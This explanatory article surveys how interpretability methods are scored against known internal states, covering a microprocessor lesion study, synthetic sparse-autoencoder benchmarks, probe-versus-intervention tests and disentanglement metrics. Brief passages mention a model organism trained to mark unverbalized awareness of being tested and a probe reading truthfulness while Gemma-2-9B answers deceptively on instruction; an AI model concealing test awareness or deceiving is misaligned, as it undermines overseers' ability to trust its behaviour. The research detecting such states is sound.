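# Scoring interpretability methods against known internal states of neural networks

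## How a network's internal state can be known, and how a score is made from it

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the network does its task well. Engineers choose the procedure, but they do not choose, and usually do not know, what the finished network computes on the way from input to output. Interpretability is the field that tries to find out. Its methods produce statements such as "this layer represents the number of objects in the picture". These statements are hard to check because there is usually no known answer to compare them with, whereas a predicted house price can be compared with the price the house later sells for. According to *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, a chapter of a textbook on interpretable machine learning, real-world data contain no ground truth for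 explanations, and only simulated data offer something resembling it.

Ground truth here means an internal state, feature or mechanism that researchers already know a network has, so they can check a method's answer against it. Anyone with a network's weights can read off every number it computes, but still lacks a correct description short enough for a person to use. Some researchers therefore build or find networks for which they have such a description, run interpretability methods on them, and count how often the methods are right.

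### Activations, features and the tools for finding them

A network processes an input layer by layer. At each layer, it computes a vector with hundreds or thousands of dimensions for each position in the input (a word of a text, a patch of an image). This vector is called an *activation*. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, for example that a text is in French. Many methods assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, so projecting an activation onto that direction gives the feature's strength. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), treats this assumption as a useful approximation and lists several counterexamples.

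A 768-dimensional space can hold only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold far more that are nearly perpendicular. In *superposition*, a network uses such directions to represent more features than it has dimensions. This causes interference, meaning that reading one feature also picks up a little of the others. It also means that a single neuron, which is one coordinate of the vector, may respond to several unrelated things.

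A *probe* is a simple classifier or regression that a researcher trains to predict a known property from activations. It needs labelled examples, so the researcher must know in advance what to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small network trained to rebuild activations from a few active units out of a large set, approximating an activation **a** as

**a** ≈ **b** + f₁**w**₁ + f₂**w**₂ + … ,

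where **b** is a constant vector and nearly all the f's are zero on any one input. Each unit is a *latent*: fᵢ is its activation, and **w**ᵢ is its decoder direction. The hope is that each latent picks out one feature of the network.

Probes and sparse autoencoders describe what activations contain. A *circuit* describes how a network carries out a given task by identifying the subset of components and connections involved. Researchers test a proposed circuit with *interventions*, in which they change an activation during a run and see how the output changes. They may delete a component's contribution, add something to it, or replace it with its value from a run on another input. This replacement is called an interchange intervention, or patching.

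### A microprocessor as a test animal

Neuroscientists faced the problem of unverifiable explanations before machine learning researchers did. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a machine that engineers understand at every level, the MOS 6502 chip used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. An earlier project had photographed the chip and recovered the wiring of its 3,510 transistors, so the state of each one could be simulated. Jonas and Kording treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours, comparable to those of an animal in an experiment.

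In the lesion experiment, Jonas and Kording forced each transistor permanently on, one at a time, and checked whether the machine still drew the first frame of each game. Forcing on any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and for another 186 it stopped exactly one. The transistors implement simple functions such as adders, which have nothing to do with any particular game, so it would be wrong to call one that stopped only Donkey Kong a "Donkey Kong transistor". Tuning curves, which plot a unit's activity against some property of the stimulus, were also misleading. The activity of a few transistors closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, though none of the five that the paper displays is directly related to that brightness.

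Other methods did better, but their correct findings explained little about how the chip processes information. Granger causality, which infers influence from whether the past of one signal helps to predict another, correctly linked the registers to the accumulator, but in Pitfall it missed the influence in the opposite direction. Jonas and Kording also compressed the activity of all the transistors into six time series and compared these with 25 signals with known purposes. Two of the series followed the chip's clock signals, and one followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory.

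The study had ground truth but no overall score. Jonas and Kording compared each result with the account of a processor taught to electrical engineering students, and judged that the results fell well short. Someone who expected less of an explanation might have been more lenient. The test was also narrow because the simulation covered only the start-up of three games, and they thought lesions would be more informative if the chip could be made to repeat a single operation. Despite these limits, their proposal to try a method on an artificial system with known workings before trusting it on an unknown one has lasted.

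A similar proposal for neural networks came up in an online debate among alignment researchers. The opening post's author imagined two methods applied to the same classifier of cat pictures, with one explanation being that the network relies on ears and whiskers and the other that it relies on eyes and tails. Both explanations are easy to understand, and nothing in them shows which is right. Sanity checks can eliminate a hopeless method but cannot decide between two that pass. The author strongly criticized the common practice of judging an explanation by whether it looks sensible, and suggested testing methods on a small network that somebody already understands completely. Methods that assign importance to parts of the input can be tested even more simply by replacing the network with plain summation, where each number's contribution to the output is exactly that number.

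One reply accepted this and added the harder condition that checking a method requires the right definition of what it is meant to find. Toy problems have ground truth because people already have exact definitions of the things in them, such as modular addition or a Fourier component. To check a method that is meant to find a network's representation of a car, or an optimisation process inside it, someone would need the right definition of a car or of optimisation, in a form that applies to vectors of numbers. The structures in real networks may also differ in kind from those in toy networks, not just in size.

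*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the point about definitions with a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish as "el doctor", where one neuron drives the choice of the masculine article. If every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor, the labels "doctor" and "male" fit the neuron equally well. The model infers gender from profession, which is a bias, if the neuron represents "doctor" but not if it represents "male". More data of the same kind cannot distinguish the two labels, but a few sentences about male nurses might.

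### Where ground truth comes from

The surest way to know an internal state is to build it in by hand. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) do this without a network. They generate 16,384 feature directions in a 768-dimensional space, randomly choose which features are present in each sample, and add up the corresponding vectors. A sparse autoencoder is then trained on these sums, with the direction and occurrences of every feature already known. Circuits can be built in too. InterpBench is a collection of small transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, whose circuits follow from the source code of short programs. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) uses 84 of these circuits and adds hand-written descriptions of what 163 components do.

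Such systems are less realistic, but their internal states are known with certainty. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge this tradeoff and call their benchmark a lower-bound test. An autoencoder that fails when features are directions by construction is unlikely to work on a language model, where nobody knows whether features are directions. Success on the benchmark is weaker evidence about how an autoencoder will perform on a language model, because the model may not meet the benchmark's assumptions.

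Ground truth can also be computed from the rules that generate the data. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision model to count black squares and rectangles in artificial images. The program that draws each image sets the number of objects, so the correct count is known for every input. This is more realistic than planting a feature, because the network was trained in the ordinary way and developed its own computation. However, the count is a fact about the input, and that the network represents it has to be inferred. The inference is partly safe here, since a model with 100% accuracy on test images must compute the count somewhere, but the rules that generate the data do not determine where or in what form.

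A third way is to train a known state into the model. A model trained to have a known property so that methods can be tested on it is called a *model organism*. In *Pando* (2026), the property is a decision tree. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), it is a link between a marker in the model's output and the model's awareness that a prompt is a test. The marker then serves as the label for that awareness. Training produces the behaviour directly, but the behaviour is evidence of the internal state only to the extent that it could not have arisen in some other way.

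Finally, people can label the parts of a network after studying them. This is the only one of the four ways that works on an existing, unmodified language model, and it is the least reliable. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent would reach the same descriptions as six circuit analyses published by human experts. One disagreement concerned an attention head, a component that moves information between positions in a text, in the small language model Pythia-160M. The experts had described it as a "previous-token head", one that attends to the word before. Haklay and colleagues ran it on 150 examples of ordinary text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that rejected the label would have lost a point for what may be the better answer. An agent's agreement with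 the experts is also hard to interpret, because the language model it used, Claude Opus 4.1, showed signs of having memorised at least one of the published analyses.

### From a known state to a number

Every score depends on four choices: which true state to test for, how to match the method's output to it, which formula to apply, and which null baseline to compare the result with. Papers often describe the formula in detail and the other choices only briefly, though any of the four can change the conclusion.

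A researcher can choose among several states to test for. In the counting model, these include the total count, whether a given patch is filled, and whether an object is a square or a rectangle. For a planted feature, a researcher can test whether the autoencoder has found the feature's direction or whether some latent is active on the right inputs, and a latent may pass one test and fail the other.

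A probe is easy to match to a true feature because the researcher chose what it would predict. A sparse autoencoder has thousands of unlabeled latents, so scoring it requires a rule for matching them to true features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes two such rules used on the same synthetic data. The mean correlation coefficient, which measures how similar learned and true directions are, pairs them one to one. That benchmark's F1 score instead assigns each latent to the true feature it correlates with best, so several latents can be matched to the same feature and all score well. To match prose explanations, Haklay and colleagues used another language model, GPT-5, to pick the closest description from the experts' list.

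A worked example shows what the formula does. Take 10,000 inputs, of which 100 contain a feature. A latent fires on 80 of these and on 120 others. *Precision* is the share of its firings that are correct, 80 of 200, or 0.40. *Recall* is the share of the feature's occurrences that it catches, 80 of 100, or 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.64 / 1.20 ≈ 0.53.

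The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller number, so a latent cannot make up for poor precision by firing everywhere. Accuracy, the share of all inputs on which the latent is right, is misleading here. It is 98.6% for this latent but 99.0% for one that never fires, which is right on all 9,900 inputs without the feature.

| Latent | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
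| Fires on 80 of the 100 and on 120 others | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 98.6% | 0.89 |
| Never fires | undefined | 0 | 0 | 99.0% | 0.50 |
| Always fires | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.0% | 0.50 |
| Fires on 200 inputs at random (average) | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 97.0% | 0.50 |

The last column gives the AUROC (also written AUC), which is the probability that a method ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. A random ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. AUROC needs no threshold, so it suits methods that return a degree rather than a yes or no. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* uses it to measure how well a probe's reading, taken before the marker appears, separates runs in which the model later emits the marker from runs in which it does not. The researchers fitted the probes on the original model, before training gave the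 marker its meaning, so the probes could not simply learn to predict the marker.

AUROC does not depend on how rare the feature is. The latent in the example scores 0.89 even though three in five of its alarms are false. This does not matter when comparing two probes on the same data, but precision is the better measure for someone who wants to act on the alarms.

The remaining choice is the null baseline, the score that a random or untrained method or network gets on the same test. This baseline depends on how latents are matched to features. A latent that fires on 200 random inputs will, on average, fire on two where the feature is active, for an F1 of about 0.01. If a researcher tests 4,096 such latents and reports the best match, that latent will fire on about nine by chance, for an F1 of around 0.06. That is still low, but it is several times the score for a single latent, and the gap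 grows with the number of candidates.

Chance is often too weak a baseline for judging a probe. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Regions of its brain seemed to respond to the people's emotions because the analysis lacked a statistical correction. In a similar test for AI, the paper passes 300 sentences from film reviews through BERT, an older language model, with its weights set at random. A simple probe on the activations still predicts above chance whether a review is positive. This happens because a random network scrambles its input without destroying it, so the activations keep information about the words that reveal the reviewer's opinion. A probe's success on a trained network may therefore have nothing to do with the training.

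The paper's remedy is to run the same method on the same architecture with random weights and report the difference. Other nulls, such as a network with one block re-randomised or a checkpoint from partway through training, suit other questions. *Pando* instead compares the method with predictions made from the model's outputs alone. If prompting the model reveals the rule, a method that examines the model's internals has added nothing, even if it scores highly.

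### Information that is readable and information that is used

The microprocessor's clock signal was clearly visible in the activity of its transistors. Similarly, a probe shows that information can be read from an activation, but not that the network uses it. Under the definition that Barez and colleagues adopt, a feature's activation must both predict the concept and be causally relevant to it. A high AUROC shows only that the activation predicts the concept, so establishing causal relevance requires an intervention or a mechanism known in advance.

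Huang and Chang tested separately whether the total count could be read from an activation and whether that activation affected the answer of their 12-layer counting model. They trained probes to read the count from patches that contain objects, and they copied the activation of such a patch from a run on one image into a run on another. In the final layers, the probes were more than 90% accurate, but copying the activation did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, the probes recovered the count poorly, but copying an activation from an image with two objects into a run on an image with one could change the answer from one to two, even though the replaced patch already contained an object. A researcher who chose layers by probe accuracy would therefore have missed the layers where these activations affected the answer.

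With three or four objects, the patches copied at the middle layer moved the answer towards the source image's count, but often not all the way, so they seem to carry partial information rather than the total. Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still collecting information from the objects at that depth and has finished by the end, but they call this account preliminary. Their evidence comes from one small model and 20 pairs of images.

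In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) looked for the same gap inside a single probe. The probe reads truthfulness from the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open language model from Google, while the model answers true-or-false questions it has been told to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the probe's direction into latents, then ranked the latents by how closely they align with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer is to them. The top 16 latents on the two lists had only two in common. Removing latents that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on the number removed. Removing latents that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and removing random latents flipped 1%.

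Some of that difference arises because the latents in the first group were picked for their influence on the answer. The difference was also smaller, 12.2% against 8.5%, when Tiwari and colleagues chose the latents on one half of the data and tested them on the other. By contrast, the probe's own reading shifted about five times as much when they removed the latents that only the probe relied on, most of which the model could lose without changing its answer.

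## Planted features in synthetic activations

Synthetic activations are sums of planted directions and don't come from a network, so there is no question of whether a network uses a feature. An autoencoder trained on these activations should recover the planted directions, and a researcher can check them one at a time.

### Making activations from a list of directions

SynthSAEBench, the benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, builds its activations as follows.

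1. Fix the directions, once. Draw 16,384 random vectors of length 1 in 768 dimensions, then adjust them slightly to reduce their overlap.
2. Decide which features fire in this sample. The most common feature fires in 40% of samples and the rarest in 0.05%. For each feature, the generator draws a number from a normal distribution, and the feature fires if the number exceeds a threshold chosen to give the right rate. The numbers are slightly correlated, so some features tend to fire together.
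3. Apply the hierarchy. Of the features, 10,880 sit in 128 trees, where each parent has four children. A child can fire only if its parent does, and at most one of the four can fire at a time. "Golden retriever" needs "dog", which needs "animal", and the same animal cannot also be a bird. The generator raises the children's initial rates to make up for the firings that these rules remove.
4. Give each firing feature a strength. Average strengths lie between 4 and 5, and a child is stronger when its parent is.
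5. Multiply each firing feature's direction by its strength, and add the results to a constant vector.

About 34 features are active in an average sample. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training an autoencoder with 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, on 200 million samples. Training takes 15 to 20 minutes on one high-end processor. They chose a narrow autoencoder because they expect a language model to have more features than any autoencoder trained on it has latents.

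### Five scores

*Explained variance* measures how well a method reconstructs the activations. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the activations, so a perfect reconstruction scores 1 and always predicting the mean scores 0. Computing it doesn't require knowing the planted features, so researchers also use it on real models.

The next three scores compare directions by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The simplest, nearest-direction similarity, averages each vector's cosine similarity to its best match. It has two versions, depending on whether each latent is matched to its nearest feature or each feature to its nearest latent.

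For the one-to-one pairing in the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the pairs with the highest total similarity. With L latents **w** and N features **d**,

MCC = (1 / min(L, N)) × the sum of |**w**ⱼ · **d**ᵢ| over the matched pairs.

(Other work uses the same name for a score based on correlations between activations.) *Uniqueness* is the number of different features that are the nearest match of at least one latent, divided by the number of latents.

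Two perpendicular features and two latents are enough to show how these scores differ.

| The two latents | Average over latents of nearest feature | Average over features of nearest latent | MCC | Uniqueness | Features matched above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy one feature each | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 2 of 2 |
| Both copy the first feature | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 1 of 2 |
| Perpendicular pair, turned 40° away from the features | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 1.0 | 0 of 2 |

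In the second row, both latents match the same feature perfectly, so averaging over latents gives 1.0 even though the autoencoder has missed half the features. One-to-one matching pairs the second latent with the other feature, to which it is perpendicular, so the MCC is (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5. The third row shows a weakness of averages, including the MCC. Neither latent is close to a true feature, yet the MCC is 0.77, higher than in the second row, where the autoencoder recovered one feature exactly.

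The fifth score, F1, tests firing instead of direction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso match each latent to the feature with the nearest direction, count the latent as firing whenever its activation is above zero, and average the F1 over latents. An autoencoder can have perfect directions and still fire wrongly, as an example in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows. Three features share two dimensions. The first feature has one dimension to itself, and the other two point in opposite directions along the other dimension. If their strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the opposite pair mostly cancels and the activation is (0.5, 0.2). An autoencoder with the right three directions gives strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. This reconstructs the activation perfectly, but the third feature's latent doesn't fire, and the strongest feature gets only the second-highest strength.

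### What random directions would score

An MCC of 0.3 sounds poor but better than nothing. Whether it is better than nothing depends on the number of dimensions. The cosine similarity of two random directions in D dimensions is roughly normally distributed around 0 with standard deviation 1/√D, and the largest of N such draws is about √(2 ln N) standard deviations out. The best match among N random directions is therefore about

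√(2 ln N / D).

The formula gives 0.40 for 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and 0.16 for 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. These values are slightly too high. The exact calculation by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gives about 0.15 in the second case, although the shortcut printed in their appendix omits the factor of 2 and would give 0.11.

The baseline is higher still when the true directions resemble one another. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) builds some of its features by mixing random directions with a single shared one. One learned direction can then resemble several true features, so the paper compares methods only within each level of mixing. At its stronger setting, a latent pointing along the shared direction would have a similarity of about 0.84 to every feature. If similarities above 0.8 count as matches, this one latent would match every feature.

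### Results on SynthSAEBench

Autoencoders differ mainly in how they decide which latents are active. An autoencoder's *L0* is the average number of latents active per input. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random seeds for each. The table below describes them and gives MCCs from newer runs in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026). Those runs used a version of the benchmark in which a child's strength does not depend on its parent's. The last row is BeFOND, the paper's own method. All the autoencoders have 4,096 latents, and the final column gives results for the same number of features in half as many dimensions.

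| Autoencoder | How it chooses active latents | MCC, 768 dimensions | MCC, 384 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | A penalty on total activation pushes most latents to zero | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Matching Pursuit | Picks one latent at a time, subtracting its contribution before the next pick | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| BatchTopK | Keeps the largest activations across a batch of inputs | 0.73 | 0.62 |
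| JumpReLU | Each latent has its own learned threshold | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Matryoshka | BatchTopK, but the first 128, 512 and 2,048 latents must also reconstruct the input by themselves | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| BeFOND | Repeatedly updates all latents, with overlapping ones suppressing each other | 0.81 | 0.80 |

In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's runs, Matryoshka autoencoders scored highest on both ground-truth metrics, MCC and F1, with F1 peaking at about 0.88, but their reconstruction was poor. No single L0 was ideal, since a higher L0 raised recall and lowered precision. The best L0 also depends on the metric. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* reports that MCC stays high as L0 grows, while F1 peaks and then falls for most kinds of autoencoder. Making feature strengths more variable raises MCC, because the directions become easier to find, but lowers F1, because weak firings become hard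 to tell from interference.

Supervised probes reached an F1 of 0.974 on the same activations, compared with the autoencoder's 0.88. The comparison favours the probes somewhat, because they had labels and a firing threshold tuned separately for each feature, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested them only on the 4,096 most common features. Still, such a probe is a single projection followed by a threshold, which is also what a JumpReLU latent computes. The autoencoder could therefore have represented these nearly perfect detectors, but its training did not find them.

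Vafaii and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to the use of a single projection. They prove that when two features overlap, no function of a single projection can give the exact probability that one of them is present, because the evidence for one depends on the evidence for the other. For example, wet grass suggests either rain or a sprinkler, but if the roof is also wet, rain becomes more likely and the sprinkler less likely, even though the grass is just as wet. BeFOND makes this kind of adjustment by letting its latents suppress one another, which matters most when overlap is high. In 256 dimensions, removing the interactions between latents cut BeFOND's MCC from 0.69 to 0.28, about what random directions would score there. The limit on single projections seems less important at 768 dimensions, given how well the probes did.

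### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

Matching Pursuit had the highest explained variance in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests but scored poorly on MCC and F1. When they reduced the number of dimensions, which increases the overlap between features, its reconstruction improved while its recovery of the features got worse. They conclude that it uses accidental overlaps between directions to rebuild the activation without finding the features that produced it.

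A rough calculation shows how much of an activation greedy selection can reconstruct from accidental overlaps alone. Suppose a dictionary contains 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, none of them a true feature. By the formula above, the best one has a similarity of about 0.15 to any given activation, so subtracting its contribution removes 0.15², or about 2%, of the squared length. Repeating this 25 times removes about 40%. In 256 dimensions, each step removes about 6%, and 25 steps remove about 80%. So with a random dictionary, greedy selection reconstructs activations better when there are fewer dimensions.

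The results from Vafaii and colleagues are less unfavorable to Matching Pursuit. Its MCC falls only from 0.71 to 0.70 when the number of dimensions halves, while BatchTopK and Matryoshka both drop to 0.62. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggested that more expressive ways of choosing latents easily overfit. But BeFOND also chooses its latents over many steps, and it has the highest MCC in the table, so the problem is probably greedy selection in particular.

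Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found a much wider gap between reconstruction and recovery, using simpler activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and let each feature fire independently, with no hierarchy and about 20 features active per sample. They matched the autoencoders to the data, with exactly 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20. They counted a feature as recovered if its similarity to the nearest latent was above 0.8, a threshold that random directions in 100 dimensions have practically no chance of passing.

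They tried two firing patterns. In one, every feature fired in 0.625% of samples. In the other, rates ranged from about 6% down to 3 in a million, which is closer to what researchers see in language models. Besides BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, they trained TopK, an older design that keeps exactly the k largest activations on each input.

| Firing rates | TopK | The other three | Explained variance |
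|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 43% of features recovered | 7–9% | about 0.71 for all four |
| Equal | 99.9% | almost none (BatchTopK: 3 of 3,200) | about 0.67 for the three that failed |

When features fired at different rates, nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. Training for reconstruction encourages this, since missing a feature that fires three times in a million samples adds almost nothing to the average error. Rare features are also slow to learn. Vafaii and colleagues show that, under plain gradient descent, the average update to an isolated feature's direction is proportional to how often the feature fires. In this experiment, the most common feature fired about 20,000 times as often as the least common. Most autoencoders are trained with the Adam algorithm, which reduces the imbalance in updates but does not remove it.

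Rarity cannot explain the equal-rate result, where three designs found almost no features even though every feature had the same chance to be learned. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) describe how training can settle on a wrong answer. Their smallest example has two perpendicular features and two latents. One latent fires for both features and points halfway between them, and the other never fires. Small changes to the encoder alone, or to the decoder alone, do not reduce the error, so training can stay there. They also show, in an approximation that treats features one at a time, that an autoencoder with more latents than there are features can reach zero error without recovering any. Cui and colleagues prove that the best autoencoder recovers the true features when these are extremely sparse, meaning that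 an activation rarely contains more than one, and that recovery generally fails otherwise. Twenty active features in 100 dimensions is far from that condition.

Korznikov and colleagues think TopK succeeded because its strict limit on the number of active features per input leaves less room for alternative solutions. They call this success an artefact of the simple setup and do not treat it as a reason to recommend TopK. On real activations, TopK had no such advantage over versions of itself with randomly frozen parts.

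### Why the two studies look so different

The first study suggests that autoencoders find most features imperfectly, while the second suggests that they find almost none. Some of the difference comes from how the studies count found features.

Korznikov and colleagues count features whose similarity is above a threshold, while the MCC is an average that also includes similarities below it. A dictionary in which every latent had a similarity of 0.75 to its feature would have an MCC of 0.75 and a recovery rate of zero.

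The MCC also leaves out features that are not paired with a latent. With 4,096 latents and 16,384 features, it averages over 4,096 pairs and omits the other 12,288 features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* includes a perfect control whose latents are copies of the first 4,096 features. This control has an MCC of 1.0, but it would score 25% on the threshold count. The average similarity between each true feature and its nearest latent would be about 0.36, because three quarters of the features would match a latent only by chance.

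The data also differ. With 20 active features in 100 dimensions, interference from the other active features is typically about 44% of a feature's own strength. With 34 in 768 dimensions, it is about 21%. Detection is therefore about twice as noisy in the smaller experiment, even though its data have no correlations or hierarchy.

An appendix by Korznikov and colleagues helps separate these causes. They trained their four architectures on SynthSAEBench and scored them by the mean of the highest cosine similarities between true and learned features.

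| Autoencoder | Explained variance, k = 20 | Mean nearest similarity, k = 20 | Explained variance, k = 100 | Mean nearest similarity, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| BatchTopK | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

The scores are still low now that the data are the same, so the choice of generator is not the main reason for the disagreement. The threshold is not the main reason either, because this score is an average. The remaining possible explanations are which features are counted, the width of the autoencoders and how they were trained. The appendix does not state the width. If the average covers all 16,384 features, as in the main experiment, 4,096 latents could reach only about 0.5, with each latent pointing midway between four features. TopK's score of 0.83 would then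 require more than 4,096 latents.

The ranking also changed, with Matryoshka first in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests but last here. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had tuned their training for synthetic data and modified Matryoshka's training loss to revive latents that stop firing. The modified loss made a large difference at low L0. Korznikov and colleagues kept the settings of their earlier experiment. Without runs that change one of these things at a time, neither ranking is much evidence of which architecture is better in general. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) similarly notes that the recovery percentages in this literature do not estimate a common rate, because they come from different generators, architectures and matching rules.

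Vafaii and colleagues have since run SynthSAEBench with 16,384 latents, enough for one per feature, and reported a separate F1 for the rarest quarter of features. BeFOND passed an MCC of 0.50 and a rare-feature F1 of 0.28 after 1,000 training updates. Versions that used ordinary gradients were still below both figures after 100,000 updates. This test is closer to the conditions Korznikov and colleagues used, and it suggests that a good score with 4,096 latents depends partly on not having to find the rare features.

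### Features that are not single directions

All these experiments rely on the assumption that features are directions, which may not hold in a language model. Some features may be curved surfaces in activation space, with different points representing different values of a property. Under the Minkowski representation hypothesis, activations lie within polytopes, many-sided shapes that arise from the way attention mixes its inputs.

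Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept this and reply that their benchmark is a best case. Nonlinear features cannot explain why sparse autoencoders fail on SynthSAEBench, though defenders of the method often suggest them as the reason for failures on language models.

The reply works for linearity, but the benchmark is not a best case in every respect. Its directions probably overlap more than those of a large model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso calculate that ten trillion random features in 6,000 dimensions would have a typical nearest overlap below 0.1. The benchmark's is 0.15, which they estimate corresponds to about a billion features in a small model such as Gemma-2-2B. The 100-dimensional experiment is even less like a large model, and an autoencoder that fails there might do better with more dimensions. Narrow autoencoders have a further disadvantage, because when features outnumber latents,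 an autoencoder can often reduce its error by blending several features into one latent, so training can make it worse at recovering individual features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider this part of the problem to be solved, because it also affects autoencoders trained on real models.

Nobody knows how many features a language model has, how strongly they correlate or how deep their hierarchies go, so these settings are guesses. The best evidence that they are reasonable is that several patterns from real models reappear in the synthetic data. In both, Matryoshka autoencoders do well on tests of latent quality but reconstruct poorly, Matching Pursuit reconstructs well but does poorly on those tests, and supervised probes beat autoencoders. BeFOND, which leads on the synthetic scores, also beat the autoencoders that Vafaii and colleagues compared it with on Gemma-2-2B. It was better at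 detecting concepts from a single latent at large dictionary widths, and at changing one attribute of an entity without disturbing others. TopK is the counterexample, since it recovers features almost perfectly in one synthetic setting but has no matching advantage on a real model.

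## Testing the similarity scores on representations of known quality

Scoring an autoencoder by the angle between learned and true directions requires the true directions, which nobody has for an ordinary trained network. But researchers often know the value of some property on every input, such as the number of objects in a picture, so they can run the network on n inputs and check how closely each learned coordinate follows the known values. The usual scores for this come from causal representation learning, a field that trains networks to recover the variables, called *factors*, behind a set of images or measurements.

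In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) tested the scores on representations they defined with formulas. They knew exactly how each representation related to the factors, so they could check whether each score was correct. Because no training is involved, a wrong score cannot be due to a badly trained network.

### Three scores and what they should detect

One of their examples is a resistor in a circuit, with four factors: temperature T, resistance R, current I and voltage V. Resistance rises linearly with temperature, R = R₀(1 + αT), and V = IR, so only two of the four can vary freely.

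Suppose a network turns observations of the circuit into m coordinates. Ideally, each coordinate is a rescaled copy of one factor. A weaker result is that the coordinates are linear mixtures of the factors, such as T + I and T − I. These mixtures keep all the information, but no coordinate corresponds to temperature alone. The theory behind a method usually predicts one of these two results, and the score should show whether the method achieved it.

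The correlation-based MCC is meant for the first result. Like the cosine-based MCC, it pairs factors with coordinates one to one, but it uses their absolute correlations instead of cosine similarities. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 62 papers from causal representation learning and a neighbouring field and found that 25 used MCC, more than any other score.

R² is the score for the weaker result. A regression predicts each factor from all the coordinates together, and R² is the share of the factor's variance that the regression explains, averaged over factors. With a linear regression, R² equals 1 whenever each factor is a linear combination of the coordinates.

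DCI-D, the disentanglement part of a set of scores called DCI, is for checking that no coordinate mixes factors. A probe predicts every factor from all the coordinates, and the researcher reads off how important each coordinate was for each factor. For coordinate i, these importances become shares p₁, …, p_d that add up to 1, and

Dᵢ = 1 + (p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_d ln p_d) / ln d.

Dᵢ is 1 if the coordinate matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all d factors. DCI-D averages Dᵢ over the coordinates and gives more weight to those with more total importance.

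The table applies the definitions to only two of the circuit's factors, T and I, under the assumptions that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance and that data is unlimited.

| Coordinates | MCC | R² | DCI-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2T and −I | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| T + I and T − I | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0 |
| T and random noise | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| T alone | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1 |

### Correlated factors

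Now suppose the circuit draws more current when it is warm, so that T and I have a correlation of ρ. Scale both to a variance of 1, and let the two coordinates be T + εI and εT + I, where ε sets the degree of mixing. The correlation between T and the first coordinate is

r = (1 + ερ) / √(1 + ε² + 2ερ).

By symmetry, I has the same correlation with the second coordinate, so the MCC is also r.

| Correlation of T and I | MCC, ε = 0.5 | MCC, ε = 1 |
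|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

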